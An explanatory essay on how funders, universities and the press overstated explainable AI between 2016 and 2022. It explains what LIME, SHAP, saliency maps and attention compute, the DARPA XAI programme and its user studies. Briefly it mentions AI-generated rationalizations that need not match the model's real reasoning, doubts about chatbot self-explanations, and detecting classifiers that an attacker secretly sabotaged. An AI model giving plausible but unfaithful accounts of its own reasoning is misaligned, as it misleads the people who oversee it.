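# How public communication overstated explainable AI between 2016 and 2022

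## What explanation methods compute and how a claim about them can be judged

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research, and now also products, meant to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The work is older than the name, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, traced it to at least the early 1990s. It gained funding and public attention in 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, credit the programme with popularising one family of techniques, those that explain a model after it has been built. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation the same year, which some scholars read as giving people a right to an explanation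 of automated decisions.

Between 2016 and 2022, funders, universities, software vendors and governments told the public that AI systems could explain their decisions. Whether such a claim was accurate depends on what the software computed. Most of these computations can be described in a paragraph each, and they answer narrower questions than the word "explanation" suggests.

### Why deep networks are black boxes

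A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "husky", by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the outputs fit a large set of examples, so no programmer writes the rules. An engineer can read every one of those numbers and still not know why a particular photograph got its label. Such a model is called a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot readily follow how it gets from one to the other.

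The term "black box" also covers secrecy. COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a black box in Rudin's sense because a company owns the formula and does not disclose it. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) adds that code is also opaque to most people because they have no training in reading it. A company could end secrecy by publishing its model, and schools could teach more people to program, but neither step would make a very large network easy to follow. That difficulty persisted after 2022. The International AI Safety Report 2026, in a passage that Computer Weekly quoted, describes the behaviour of general-purpose models as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

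Researchers try to make a model's outputs understandable in two ways. Some build an inherently interpretable model, one simple or constrained enough that its structure shows how it reached an output. Rudin's example is a list of three if-then rules that uses only a person's age and number of past crimes, and predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS does with more than 130 inputs. Others keep the black box and, after training, use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation of its output. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because one that always matched the model would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. If the explanations match the model 90% of the time, the user cannot tell which ones are wrong.

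Simple models are not automatically interpretable. Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a linear formula with very many variables, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that inherent interpretability is a claim that still has to be verified.

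### What the methods take in and put out

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs one input and the ability to run the model on variations of it. The software makes altered copies of the input, deleting some words from a text or greying out some patches of a photograph, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple model *g*, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to those outputs. Formally it looks for the *g* that minimises

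L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where *f* is the black box, L is the misfit between *g* and *f* on the altered copies, πₓ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original input, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. What comes out is a short list of words or patches with positive and negative weights. In the paper's opening illustration a model predicts flu, and the list has "sneeze" and "headache" in favour and "no fatigue" against. At no point does LIME look inside the network.

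Shapley-based attribution borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a joint cost or payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP family of methods on it. The method takes an input, a model and a baseline, which is the reference input, or set of inputs, that stands for "feature absent". Starting from the baseline, it switches the features to their actual values one at a time and notes how much the output moves at each step. It does this for every possible order, and a feature's score is its average effect. In symbols, the score of feature *i* among *n* features is

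φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

summed over every set S of the other features, with v(S) the output when only the features in S have their actual values. The scores add up exactly to the gap between the model's output and its output at the baseline. Because the number of sets doubles with each added feature, practical software approximates, often by assuming that features vary independently. On census data, as Faculty's *Getting explainability right part 2* points out, that assumption can produce imaginary people such as a married single 17-year-old with a doctorate, and the model's outputs for them feed into the scores.

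Explanation methods for images usually produce a saliency map. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) take an image and a class such as "husky" and compute the derivative of the network's score for that class with respect to every pixel. They take the absolute value of each derivative, keep the largest across the colour channels, and draw the result as a heat map. The brightest pixels are those where a tiny change would change the score most. The map does not show what the network does with those pixels. Rudin gives an example where the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look essentially alike.

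Unlike these methods, attention weights are part of the model. Many language networks contain a component that gives each word in a text a weight, with the weights summing to one, and passes the weighted average to the next stage. Displaying the weights as a heat map over the words takes almost no extra work. According to Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, researchers often presented such maps as showing how the model worked without having tested whether highly weighted words were responsible for the output. Jain and Wallace concluded from their experiments that these words mostly were not. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on how explanation is defined.

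Of the explanation methods, generated text reads most like a reason a person would give. In *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), Hendricks, Akata and colleagues trained a network to take a bird photograph and the predicted species and write a sentence that fits both, for example that the bird is a western grebe because of its long white neck, yellow beak and red eye. The training sentences were people's descriptions of bird photographs, which had not been collected as reasons for a classification. Hendricks and colleagues explicitly distinguished "introspection", which describes how a model determines its output, from "justification", which describes how the visible evidence fits that output, and chose to produce justification.

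Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) were just as open in *Rationalization*, writing that the explanations their system produced, which they called rationalizations, "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process". They recorded 12 people thinking aloud while playing the arcade game *Frogger*, built a grammar from 225 pairs of moves and remarks, and trained a translation network to turn a software player's moves into sentences like those remarks.

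### Faithfulness and plausibility

The bird captions and the *Frogger* remarks can be convincing without describing the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg adopted two existing terms for this distinction, faithfulness and plausibility, and urged researchers to stop conflating them. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the way the model produced its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. They worried about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a sensible-looking explanation and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

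An explanation system can help its users while being wholly unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine one that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to likely errors, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. A trial in which explanations improve people's decisions is therefore good evidence that the explanations are useful, but no evidence that they are faithful.

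An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model computes them. Rudin considers a rearrest model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Since race correlates with both in US data, a second model that relied on race could reproduce most of the predictions. An explanation drawn from the second model ("because this person is black") would be wrong about the first, which does not use race.

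Researchers measure faithfulness indirectly, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation by reading it would not need the explanation. They erase the words that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes, or they check whether near-identical inputs with the same output get similar explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg think that every method will fail some test of this kind, and they propose judging faithfulness by degree, asking whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or range of inputs. This standard is also fair for public claims, because a single counterexample does not make a method worthless.

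There is still no settled way to measure whether an explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that conclusions about faithfulness vary with the task and the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that researchers need to justify their choice of measure, using the notices in which banks explain credit refusals as its example. Chatbots that explain their own answers have revived the dispute. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that these self-explanations reflect real introspection and finds existing tests unsuited to them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations help other models predict what the chatbot will do, correcting roughly a third of the wrong predictions in the best cases. A model's explanation of itself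 can evidently contain information about its behaviour, which is a reason to test each claim separately.

### One small model, several explanations

It is easiest to see how narrow these outputs are in a model small enough to work by hand. Suppose a model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Faculty, an AI company with its own explanation method to promote, uses nearly this rule in its post, in which a factory machine is certain to fail when its generator and back-up generator have both failed. Here, 1 means "has failed". Both generators are down, so the input is (1,1) and the model outputs 1. An engineer wants to know why.

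The Shapley values here use (0,0), where both generators work, as the baseline. The two inputs can switch to "failed" in only two orders. If the main generator switches first, the output stays at 0 until the back-up also switches, which moves it to 1. In the opposite order, the main generator moves the output from 0 to 1. Each input's Shapley value is the average of its contributions in the two orders, (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The two values add up to 1, the difference between the output at (1,1) and the output at (0,0).

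If the baseline is instead (1,0), a day when the main generator was already down, that generator has the same value in the baseline and the actual input. Switching it changes nothing, so its score is 0 and the back-up's is 1. The model, input and formula are unchanged.

The model outputs 1 for (1,1) and 0 for (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). A LIME-style linear fit that weights all four points equally gives −0.25 + 0.5 × (first input) + 0.5 × (second input). This formula predicts 0.75 at (1,1) and is off by 0.25 at every point. LIME itself would give more weight to points near (1,1), the input being explained. If the weight halves for each value that differs from (1,1), both slopes rise to about 0.67 and the prediction at (1,1) rises to about 0.89. The scores therefore depend on the chosen weighting.

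| Calculation at (1,1) | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, baseline (0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley, baseline (1,0) | 0 | 1 |
| Linear fit, equal weights (predicts 0.75) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear fit, weight halved per changed input (predicts 0.89) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

None of these numbers is wrong. The pair 0.5 and 0.5 splits the change from "both working" to "both failed" evenly between the generators, but the engineer cannot tell from it that both failures were necessary. If the machine instead failed when *either* generator failed, the Shapley values at (1,1) against (0,0) would still be 0.5 and 0.5, and the equal-weight slopes would still be 0.5. Yet repairing one generator saves the machine only under the original rule. Someone refused a loan likewise cannot tell from a list of scores whether fixing one item would be enough.

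The pair 0 and 1 is correct given the baseline, but it misleads a person who doesn't know the baseline by suggesting that the main generator is irrelevant. The linear fit's shortfall of 0.25 is useful because it shows that a weighted sum cannot express "both together". Ribeiro and colleagues anticipated that a highly non-linear model might have no faithful explanation of this form, and they suggested estimating the misfit and showing it to the user. Disagreement between methods therefore doesn't prove that one of them has malfunctioned. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, expect LIME and SHAP to give different answers even where both are faithful, because the two methods rest on different assumptions.

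### Judging a public claim

For each public claim, the following sections cover what the speaker said, what the method computed, what researchers and the method's makers knew at the time, and what later tests found.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) report in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that people justify Shapley values by citing a proof that the method is the only one with certain good properties. The broad form of this claim is that Shapley scores are the one correct way to divide up a prediction. The software, however, divides the prediction relative to a baseline or data distribution that someone chose. This was public in 2017, when Lundberg and Lee stated their theorem for a given way of representing absent features and listed independence and linearity as simplifying assumptions.

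Sundararajan and Najmi later showed that Shapley methods give very different results from one another, and that some assign importance to features the model never uses. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for fairly rich models SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour. The 2017 theorem still holds, but the broad claim was false from the start because it left out a published condition.

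A claim is false when made if it contradicts what the method computes or what its makers had already written. Advertising the bird captions as a view of the network's inner workings would be false in this sense, given what Hendricks and colleagues had said about them. A claim is unsupported when made if nobody had yet run the test needed to support it. "Explanations help loan officers catch the model's errors" is unsupported until someone has tested it with loan officers, though it may still turn out to be true. A stated goal is neither false nor unsupported in these senses. A funder who says that a programme aims at understandable AI has misled no one if the programme falls short, but it is misleading to report the aim as an achievement. An experiment from 2020 can show that a claim made in 2017 was wrong, but not that the person who made it should have known.

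Lipton's paper is the best single marker of what people knew at the start of the period. It appeared at a machine-learning workshop in June 2016, though the commonly read text is a revision from March 2017. Lipton objected that researchers kept declaring models interpretable without saying what they meant. The paper separated transparency (how the model works) from post-hoc explanation (what else can be learned from the model) and described several weaknesses of post-hoc explanation. A saliency map holds only for one exact image and may change greatly if a single pixel moves. A text generator that learns from human explanations may not describe the system's decisions, "however plausible they appear". A developer who tunes explanations to satisfy people could, deliberately or not, produce "misleading but plausible explanations", much as an admissions office may cite "leadership" to cover discrimination.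 Discussing the proposed European right to explanation, Lipton asked how anyone could prove that an explanation was correct and not merely soothing, and found little published work on how a person might contest one.

Lipton accepted that post-hoc explanations could be informative and had the advantage of leaving an accurate model unchanged. He also warned that a rigid demand for transparency might sacrifice predictive power that patients need. He asked only that researchers settle on a definition, state what an explanation is for, and show evidence that it serves that purpose. Press officers and legislators may well never have seen his workshop paper, but researchers and the companies that employed them could easily have learned of his doubts.

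The funding documents, press releases, news stories, product pages and policy papers in the following sections are selected cases, not a random sample. They can establish that particular overstatements occurred, who made them and what had already been published against them, but not how common overstatement was. Estimating that would require a random sample of everything institutions published about explainable AI in those years, including the many careful statements that no one had reason to remember.

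## The DARPA funding call of 2016 and what the programme reported

DARPA posted its call for proposals on 10 August 2016. Such a call tells universities and companies what the agency wants to fund and how it will compare their bids, so it mostly states aims. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) called for a set of machine-learning techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. End users here are people who rely on the output of a system they did not build. DARPA's examples were an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from data-analysis software, and a test operator who must decide how to use a new autonomous system on future missions.

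The agency also gave its reasons. Early AI programs reasoned with symbols that people could largely read, and they could print a trace of their steps, but they were expensive to build and broke down in the real world. The machine-learning systems that replaced them worked better but were harder to explain. DARPA concluded that explainable AI "will be essential" if users were to understand and manage the new systems. It cited no study for this, so the statement was unsupported when made, by the standard set out earlier. People manage many machines they cannot explain, and the programme still had to find out whether explanations would help them manage these.

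The programme's manager, David Gunning, met prospective bidders the next day. In a slide deck with the same title as the call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, he told them to expect 8 to 12 development teams, each costing roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year for four years (Gunning, 2016).

### Three ways to produce an explanation

DARPA described three strategies and said that bidders could combine them or propose something else.

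The first, deep explanation, meant changing deep networks, or adding to them, so that they either learn features people can name or generate their own explanations. Among its examples, DARPA cited the bird-caption system of Hendricks and colleagues, which it accurately described as a second network that produces explanations without explicitly identifying the features the original network used.

Under the heading of interpretable models, DARPA sought alternatives to deep networks that had a structure people could follow, such as lists of if-then rules learned from data. Rudin co-wrote the paper it cited for those lists. DARPA thought such models worth funding "even if their performance is less than optimal".

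Model induction meant treating any model as a black box, experimenting on it, and inferring a simpler model that behaves approximately the same way. DARPA gave LIME as the example. Elsewhere in the call, it described this approach as inferring approximate models "solely for the purpose of explanation". It went further, suggesting that developers might use story generation to "rationalize" (DARPA's quotation marks) plausible explanations of the system's reasoning. Such a story is designed to be plausible, and DARPA did not ask bidders in that passage to check it against what the model had computed. The *Frogger* system that Ehsan and colleagues described a year later fits the suggestion closely.

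This was one sentence in a call of more than fifty pages, and it began with "it may be possible". The call has many such hedges, and a researcher who read it in 2016 would have got a fair picture of how little anyone could yet do. DARPA wrote that none of its examples was a complete solution and that recent work on deep networks had taken "several small steps towards explainability". The one explanation interface it presented as an example to follow had been evaluated with users, but it explained a very simple text classifier. DARPA also described measuring explanations as a research challenge in its own right.

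### What the evaluation would measure

The evaluation had seven steps. Developers would receive a problem with training data or a simulator, train an explainable model on it, and attach an interface. A user would then do a related task while the system made and explained its decisions, and the explanations would contribute "positively or negatively" to the user's performance. A government evaluator would measure the model's accuracy and how effective the explanations were. As a baseline, the evaluator would run existing machine-learning systems with a basic interface. The teams would work on test problems of their own choosing for the first 18 months and on common problems for the following 30 months.

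The call included a figure showing how to measure an explanation's effectiveness, and Gunning showed bidders the same framework. The table below lists the framework's five headings. The right-hand column applies the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which DARPA did not use.

| Heading | What the evaluator would look at | Would it expose an unfaithful explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Users' ratings of clarity and usefulness | No, since a convincing fiction can score well |
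| Mental model | Whether users understand single decisions and the whole model, know its strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what it will do | Partly: it exposes an explanation that leads to wrong predictions, but not one that gets the outputs right for the wrong reasons |
| Task performance | Whether explanations improve users' decisions | No, since an unfaithful explanation can still help |
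| Trust | Whether users trust and use the system appropriately | Only indirectly, through misplaced reliance |
| Correctability ("extra credit") | Whether users can identify and correct errors | Often, since a repair aimed at the wrong cause tends to fail |

None of the measures tested faithfulness directly. Correctability came closest, but DARPA was least hopeful about it. The agency warned that the capabilities on its list might not all be achievable, and that correcting mistakes was beyond most machine learning systems of the time.

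DARPA also wanted fully automated checks that developers could run often. A word-deletion test of faithfulness could have served as one. By 2019 the programme's leaders had set that idea aside. In their progress report that year, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha wrote that automatic measurement would be convenient but that the evaluator had to judge explanations by how they help people. Their revised list of measures uses "accuracy" twice, once for the model's performance and once for something users rate subjectively. Users who don't know how the model works cannot judge whether an explanation of it is accurate.

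This was a choice of emphasis, and people in the programme knew that it left out whether an explanation was faithful to the model. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review written for DARPA, reported another researcher's proposal that a good explanation must be correct as well as useful. The team led by the University of California, Berkeley named explaining the model's behaviour accurately as one of its two main challenges. Teams could test faithfulness, but the programme did not require all of them to.

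The evaluation was well designed for the question it addressed. Gunning and Aha describe four conditions: the new system with explanations, the new system without them, the new system with partial explanations, and an ordinary system without explanations. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the explanations, whereas comparing only the new system with the ordinary one would have mixed that effect with the effect of a better model.

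### "I know when to trust you"

Gunning summarised the programme for bidders in two pictures. One, headed "Today", shows a user responding to a machine's recommendation with questions, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" The other, headed "XAI", shows the same user, who now understands the machine's choices, can tell when it will fail and what caused its mistakes, and says "I know when to trust you".

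The prose of the call was more cautious. In it, DARPA wanted users to trust a system "appropriately", which a researcher can test by checking whether people accept its good advice and reject its bad advice more often than before. Knowing when to trust the system is a much higher standard. The next slide repeated the picture beside a text version of the aims, in which users would learn how to correct the system's mistakes "(perhaps)", a qualification missing from the picture.

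The slide misled no one when it was shown as a diagram of a goal to people about to compete for money to reach it. But the picture was easy to reuse without its caveats. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a programme update from November of that year, set the user's questions beside a list of fields that ran from medicine and finance to law and transport, well beyond the two military problems in the call. Gunning and Aha printed the two pictures in 2019 under the headings "Today" and "Tomorrow", with a cat as the example. Today's system reports a cat with a probability of 0.93, and tomorrow's adds that it has fur, whiskers and claws. The heading "Tomorrow" presents an aim as a forecast. The example also shows how easily a plausible account can be mistaken for an explanation, because fur, whiskers and claws are reasons why a person would call something a cat, and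 a network may have relied on something else. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) reprinted the concept diagram for readers outside the programme.

### The graph of accuracy against explainability

The programme's most influential picture was probably a graph that Gunning drew for bidders, with accuracy on the vertical axis, explainability on the horizontal, and about a dozen families of methods plotted on it. It illustrated what DARPA had called "an inherent tension" between a model's predictive accuracy and its explainability. DARPA said the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, are less accurate. New techniques were supposed to move the points towards more explainability without losing accuracy. The slide was labelled "notional", meaning that the positions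 did not come from measurements.

In a paper arguing against explaining black boxes at all, Rudin criticised the graph of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin called it "a fictional depiction", noted that it had no data behind it and no units on its axes, and asked which algorithms a proper version would compare. Rudin argued that it would be unfair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are inaccurate. Rudin credits the graph to the DARPA call, but none of the call's captioned figures is about the trade-off. The source may be a small plot of learning performance against explanation effectiveness in Gunning's slides, where it is part of a diagram of the programme's structure.

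Rudin objected not only to the drawing but also to the idea that more interpretable models are always less accurate. Rudin reported that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on tables of meaningful quantities, such as age or number of past arrests. One example was a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpretability led to larger gains in accuracy, because researchers who could read a model were able to notice problems in the data, fix them and train again. The most accurate models they ended up with were simple ones. Rudin accepted that deep learning had brought major gains in image recognition, but argued that researchers could build some interpretability into those models too. On this view, believing that the trade-off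 always holds is harmful because it leads researchers to stop trying to build interpretable models.

This counts only partly against DARPA, which had written "often", marked its graph as notional, and set aside one of its three strategies for the kind of model Rudin builds. But it could not support the word "inherent". In 2016 the pattern fairly described image and speech recognition, but nobody had shown that it held for credit scores or parole decisions.

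Later accounts of the trade-off between accuracy and explainability were inconsistent in how they qualified it. Gunning and Aha softened the text to "there seems to be an inherent tension" and kept the word "notional" there, but they dropped it from the caption under their graph and changed the description of decision trees from "less accurate" to "the least accurate". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a review of the research literature, referred to "the existence of a tradeoff", though it stated only that making a model easier to understand "could eventually" make its decisions worse. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) included its own graph, based on earlier work, and noted that it might be "somewhat over-simplified". DARPA was still showing the trade-off in July 2021, again as notional, after its teams had spent four years measuring both accuracy and the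 effects of explanations.

Later evidence mostly supports Rudin on the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin and colleagues restated in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that interpretable models do not generally lose accuracy, least of all on tabular data. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison in which the best black-box method beat the main transparent one by less than 5% in accuracy on average. It also describes a study by Andrew Bell and colleagues, who tested models on real policy problems and asked people to anticipate the outputs and identify the important features. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but they also found that the interpretable models were not inherently easier for people to explain, which complicates Rudin's argument. Belief in the trade-off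 has persisted despite these results. *NeuroRule* (2026) reports experiments against it but still introduces it as a common observation in the literature.

### What the teams built and what changed on the way

DARPA chose 11 development teams, and a twelfth group, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. Five of the teams worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomous systems and three on both. Their methods varied widely. Raytheon BBN matched single units in a network to concepts such as "wheels" and "handlebars", so that software could describe the network's activity in words. Rutgers University chose a few training examples that would best teach a person what a model had inferred. The University of Texas at Dallas built probabilistic models designed from the start to be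 readable. Oregon State University, whose grant received its own press coverage, worked on software that plays strategy games.

From outside, the programme appeared to focus more on explaining existing models than on building readable ones. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) described it as largely focused on explaining single decisions of deep-learning models after the fact. Afroogh and colleagues likewise credit the programme with popularising post-hoc methods.

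*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek, *Applied AI Letters*, 2021) reported that the programme had dropped the common test problems. It also reported that the computational model of explanation, which was meant to predict how well a given explanation would work, had proved unachievable. The 2019 progress report had already shown signs of both changes. It called the final phase "Government Evaluations" instead of the call's "Comparative Evaluations", and the developers helped to select the problems. Its schedule had the psychologists developing a "theoretical" model of explanation, whereas the call had asked for a computational one.

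Losing the common problems mattered because DARPA had promised future developers a range of options between performance and explainability. When one team explains a drone simulator and another explains photographs, their scores can't be plotted on the same graph, and nobody can say which of the three strategies gives the most explanation for the least loss of accuracy. This is probably part of the reason the 2021 graph was still a sketch.

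The retrospective's broadest conclusion was that there is no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. This statement is more credible because the funder had spent four years and a large budget on the subject and had little to gain from making it.

### When explanations helped

In July 2021 Matt Turek of DARPA presented the results to the US National Academies. He reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. About 10,800 worked through an experiment on their own, for instance on Amazon's marketplace for online piecework, and a research team guided the other 1,900. Turek did not report how many participants were analysts or operators, the people for whom DARPA had commissioned the work.

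Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that did not. This finding concerns satisfaction, and people may well prefer an explanation that is wrong. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Turek listed these takeaways without effect sizes, so they show the direction of the results but not their size.

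Some of the individual projects had more definite results. In work with GE Healthcare on collapsed lungs, radiologists who saw examples chosen by the Rutgers method could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. The examples had evidently taught them about the algorithm, which is useful for catching its errors but is not the same as better diagnosis. A Berkeley technique called Guided Zoom used an explanation algorithm to check whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in training, and to revise its answer if not. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on photographs of birds, and by 1.4 points each on dogs and aircraft. These explanations improved the model without a person reading them. At Carnegie Mellon, a person with an explanation tool was better than the automated systems of September 2020 at finding classifiers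 that an attacker had secretly sabotaged. Error correction, which DARPA had listed as extra credit, therefore produced some of the programme's clearest successes, though mostly in work that a developer would do.

The most candid account comes from the team led by the company Charles River Analytics. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) describe a network that played the Atari game *Amidar* about as well as a person and appeared to dodge enemies and head for unvisited parts of the board. They wanted explanations of the form "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would have gone straight on had the enemy not been there", but their software produced nothing sensible. After much debugging, they began to suspect that the problem was the network itself. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player's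 character elsewhere, and the network's score collapsed each time. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met. They compared it to an actor who leaves the stage because the script says so and has no idea what to do in any other scene.

This result matters to anyone who promises explanations, because a text generator trained on human commentary could easily have produced "it went west to avoid the enemy", which would have fitted what people saw on the screen but been false. Druce and colleagues found this out because they tested their explanations by changing the game.

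Their final study used a small battle in the game *StarCraft II*, after an earlier, more complex version proved impossible to explain to a layperson in an hour. Participants could command two groups of soldiers themselves or hand one to an AI helper. The researchers had planted faults in the helper. For example, it would stop fighting if an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. The helper performed badly in about a third of the rounds. With explanations, participants understood it better and scored higher. They learned when to leave it switched off, and some lured enemies out of the corner that triggered the fault. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations.

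That is good evidence for the programme's central idea. The researchers had written the faults themselves, so they knew why the AI had failed, which hardly anyone knows with a deployed system. The conditions were also favourable. The faults were short rules, the participants already had 50 to 100 hours of practice at the game, and an experimenter took them through the interface and had them read explanations aloud. Even so, some participants understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail in that way. Others decided that the AI was "scared of the big enemies". Druce and colleagues suggested that a simpler and less capable AI might make a better teammate than a complex one, which is close to Rudin's conclusion.

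DARPA therefore met its aim of producing new techniques, and it ran far more user studies than most earlier research on explanation. It met its aim for end users in part, since explanations helped people understand a system and decide when to use it under the right conditions. It did not produce the comparison between strategies or the predictive theory. "I know when to trust you" was true, at most, of some participants facing planted faults in a small game. The programme's leaders published most of these limits themselves. But people restating the 2016 goal sometimes left out the word "appropriately", which had described how users should trust AI systems. Clancey, who co-wrote one of the psychology team's essays, quotes the goal on the page *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* as enabling users "to better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

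### Funding calls in Europe

European funders made the same mistake in a call for proposals, where it mattered more. CHIST-ERA, a consortium of national research agencies, offered about €16 million in its *Call 2019 for Research Proposals* (2019) for two topics, one of them explainable machine learning. The objective was simply "to make machine learning-based AI explainable". The funders asked applicants to measure how well explanations worked, "for example by evaluating how transparency, trust and usability are enhanced". By that measure, an explanation that persuades people to trust a faulty system counts as a success, whereas DARPA's framework would have counted it as a failure.

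In other respects CHIST-ERA was more careful than DARPA. It expected that developers would have to design explanation into a system from the start, including how they collect data, though it also invited methods for existing systems. It asked for objective benchmarks, and for work on what level of explanation the law and ethics require and for whom. It also gave a legal reason that DARPA had not, that a "right to an explanation" for decisions that affect individuals was "likely in the future". The General Data Protection Regulation had by then applied for more than a year, so the funders evidently did not think it had settled the matter.

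The German research ministry ran a programme called "Explainability and Transparency of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence". Paderborn University's *EML4U* describes a project funded by one of the programme's grants. The researchers aimed to learn which explanations help a user update a model from time to time when labelling data by hand is expensive. This aim is much narrower than the programme's title suggests, and it can be tested by experiment.

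## University press releases and news stories about AI that explains itself

In June 2017 Oregon State University announced that eight of its computer science professors had won $6.5 million over four years from DARPA's programme. It said they would develop a way "to look inside that black box, by getting the program to explain" its decisions to people. That wording conflates describing how a model decides with justifying its decision, which Hendricks and colleagues had distinguished in their work on bird captions.

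Alan Fern, who led the project, hoped for "very natural" explanations made of sentences and visualizations. He said nobody would use such systems for critical applications without "some level of trust", and that explanations were one important way to build it. In its call, DARPA had asked for appropriate trust, but the announcement omitted that qualification. It was otherwise a fair statement of aims, and it said the work would start with strategy games such as *StarCraft*.

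### From a strategy game to self-driving cars

News sites made the project's goal sound bigger. Futurism's *DARPA Is Working to Make AI More Trustworthy* repeated Fern's remarks under the subheading "Cracking the AI Black Box". Gizmodo's *Would You Feel Safer If Your Self-Driving Car Could Explain Itself?* said the system would let people "weigh in on those decisions as they're being made", then discussed machines that may one day have to kill enemy soldiers. It did warn that people might never understand everything a future AI does.

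Gunning's November 2017 update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes DARPA's plan for autonomous systems. The machine explains its behaviour in a review after the mission, and the operator then decides which tasks to give it next time. Neither this plan nor the university's promises included stepping in while a decision was under way. The idea of a running commentary was older than the Oregon State grant. In August 2016, Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* had described the call as an investment in AI "that can explain itself as it works". The timing of the explanation matters for human oversight because a person reviewing a machine's record has more time to think than a person in a moving car.

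Fern was more candid in a longer Scientific American article, *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, published in August 2017. Fern said a complete explanation would trace every firing of every node in the network and would be "completely uninterpretable to a human". The team therefore planned to train a second network to pick out the activity that mattered most to a decision. The magazine called the result more meaningful "if less exacting" and said a full fix was years away. The shorter stories had not mentioned that a readable explanation has to leave things out.

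Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, summarised the Oregon State team's tests of its explanations on people. In the first experiment, 124 participants with no training in AI watched an AI-controlled tank choose which of four areas to attack. One group got no explanations, one saw saliency maps, one saw bar charts of the rewards the AI expected from each choice, and one saw both. All participants tried to predict each of 14 moves and, at the end, described in writing how the AI worked.

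Only the group with both kinds of explanation described the AI significantly better than the group with none. The bar charts helped people predict moves more than the maps did, but success varied greatly from move to move in every group. There was no evidence that anyone improved with practice.

The researchers suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the AI because the AI had no coherent model of the game. They built another AI, which plans by searching a tree of possible futures, and compared it with one that does not look ahead. With 11 participants in each group, people made 48 comments on the planning AI's reasoning that drew on its explanations, compared with 20 for the other AI. The full search tree is a complete and correct explanation of each move, but it is so large that the team had to show people a small part.

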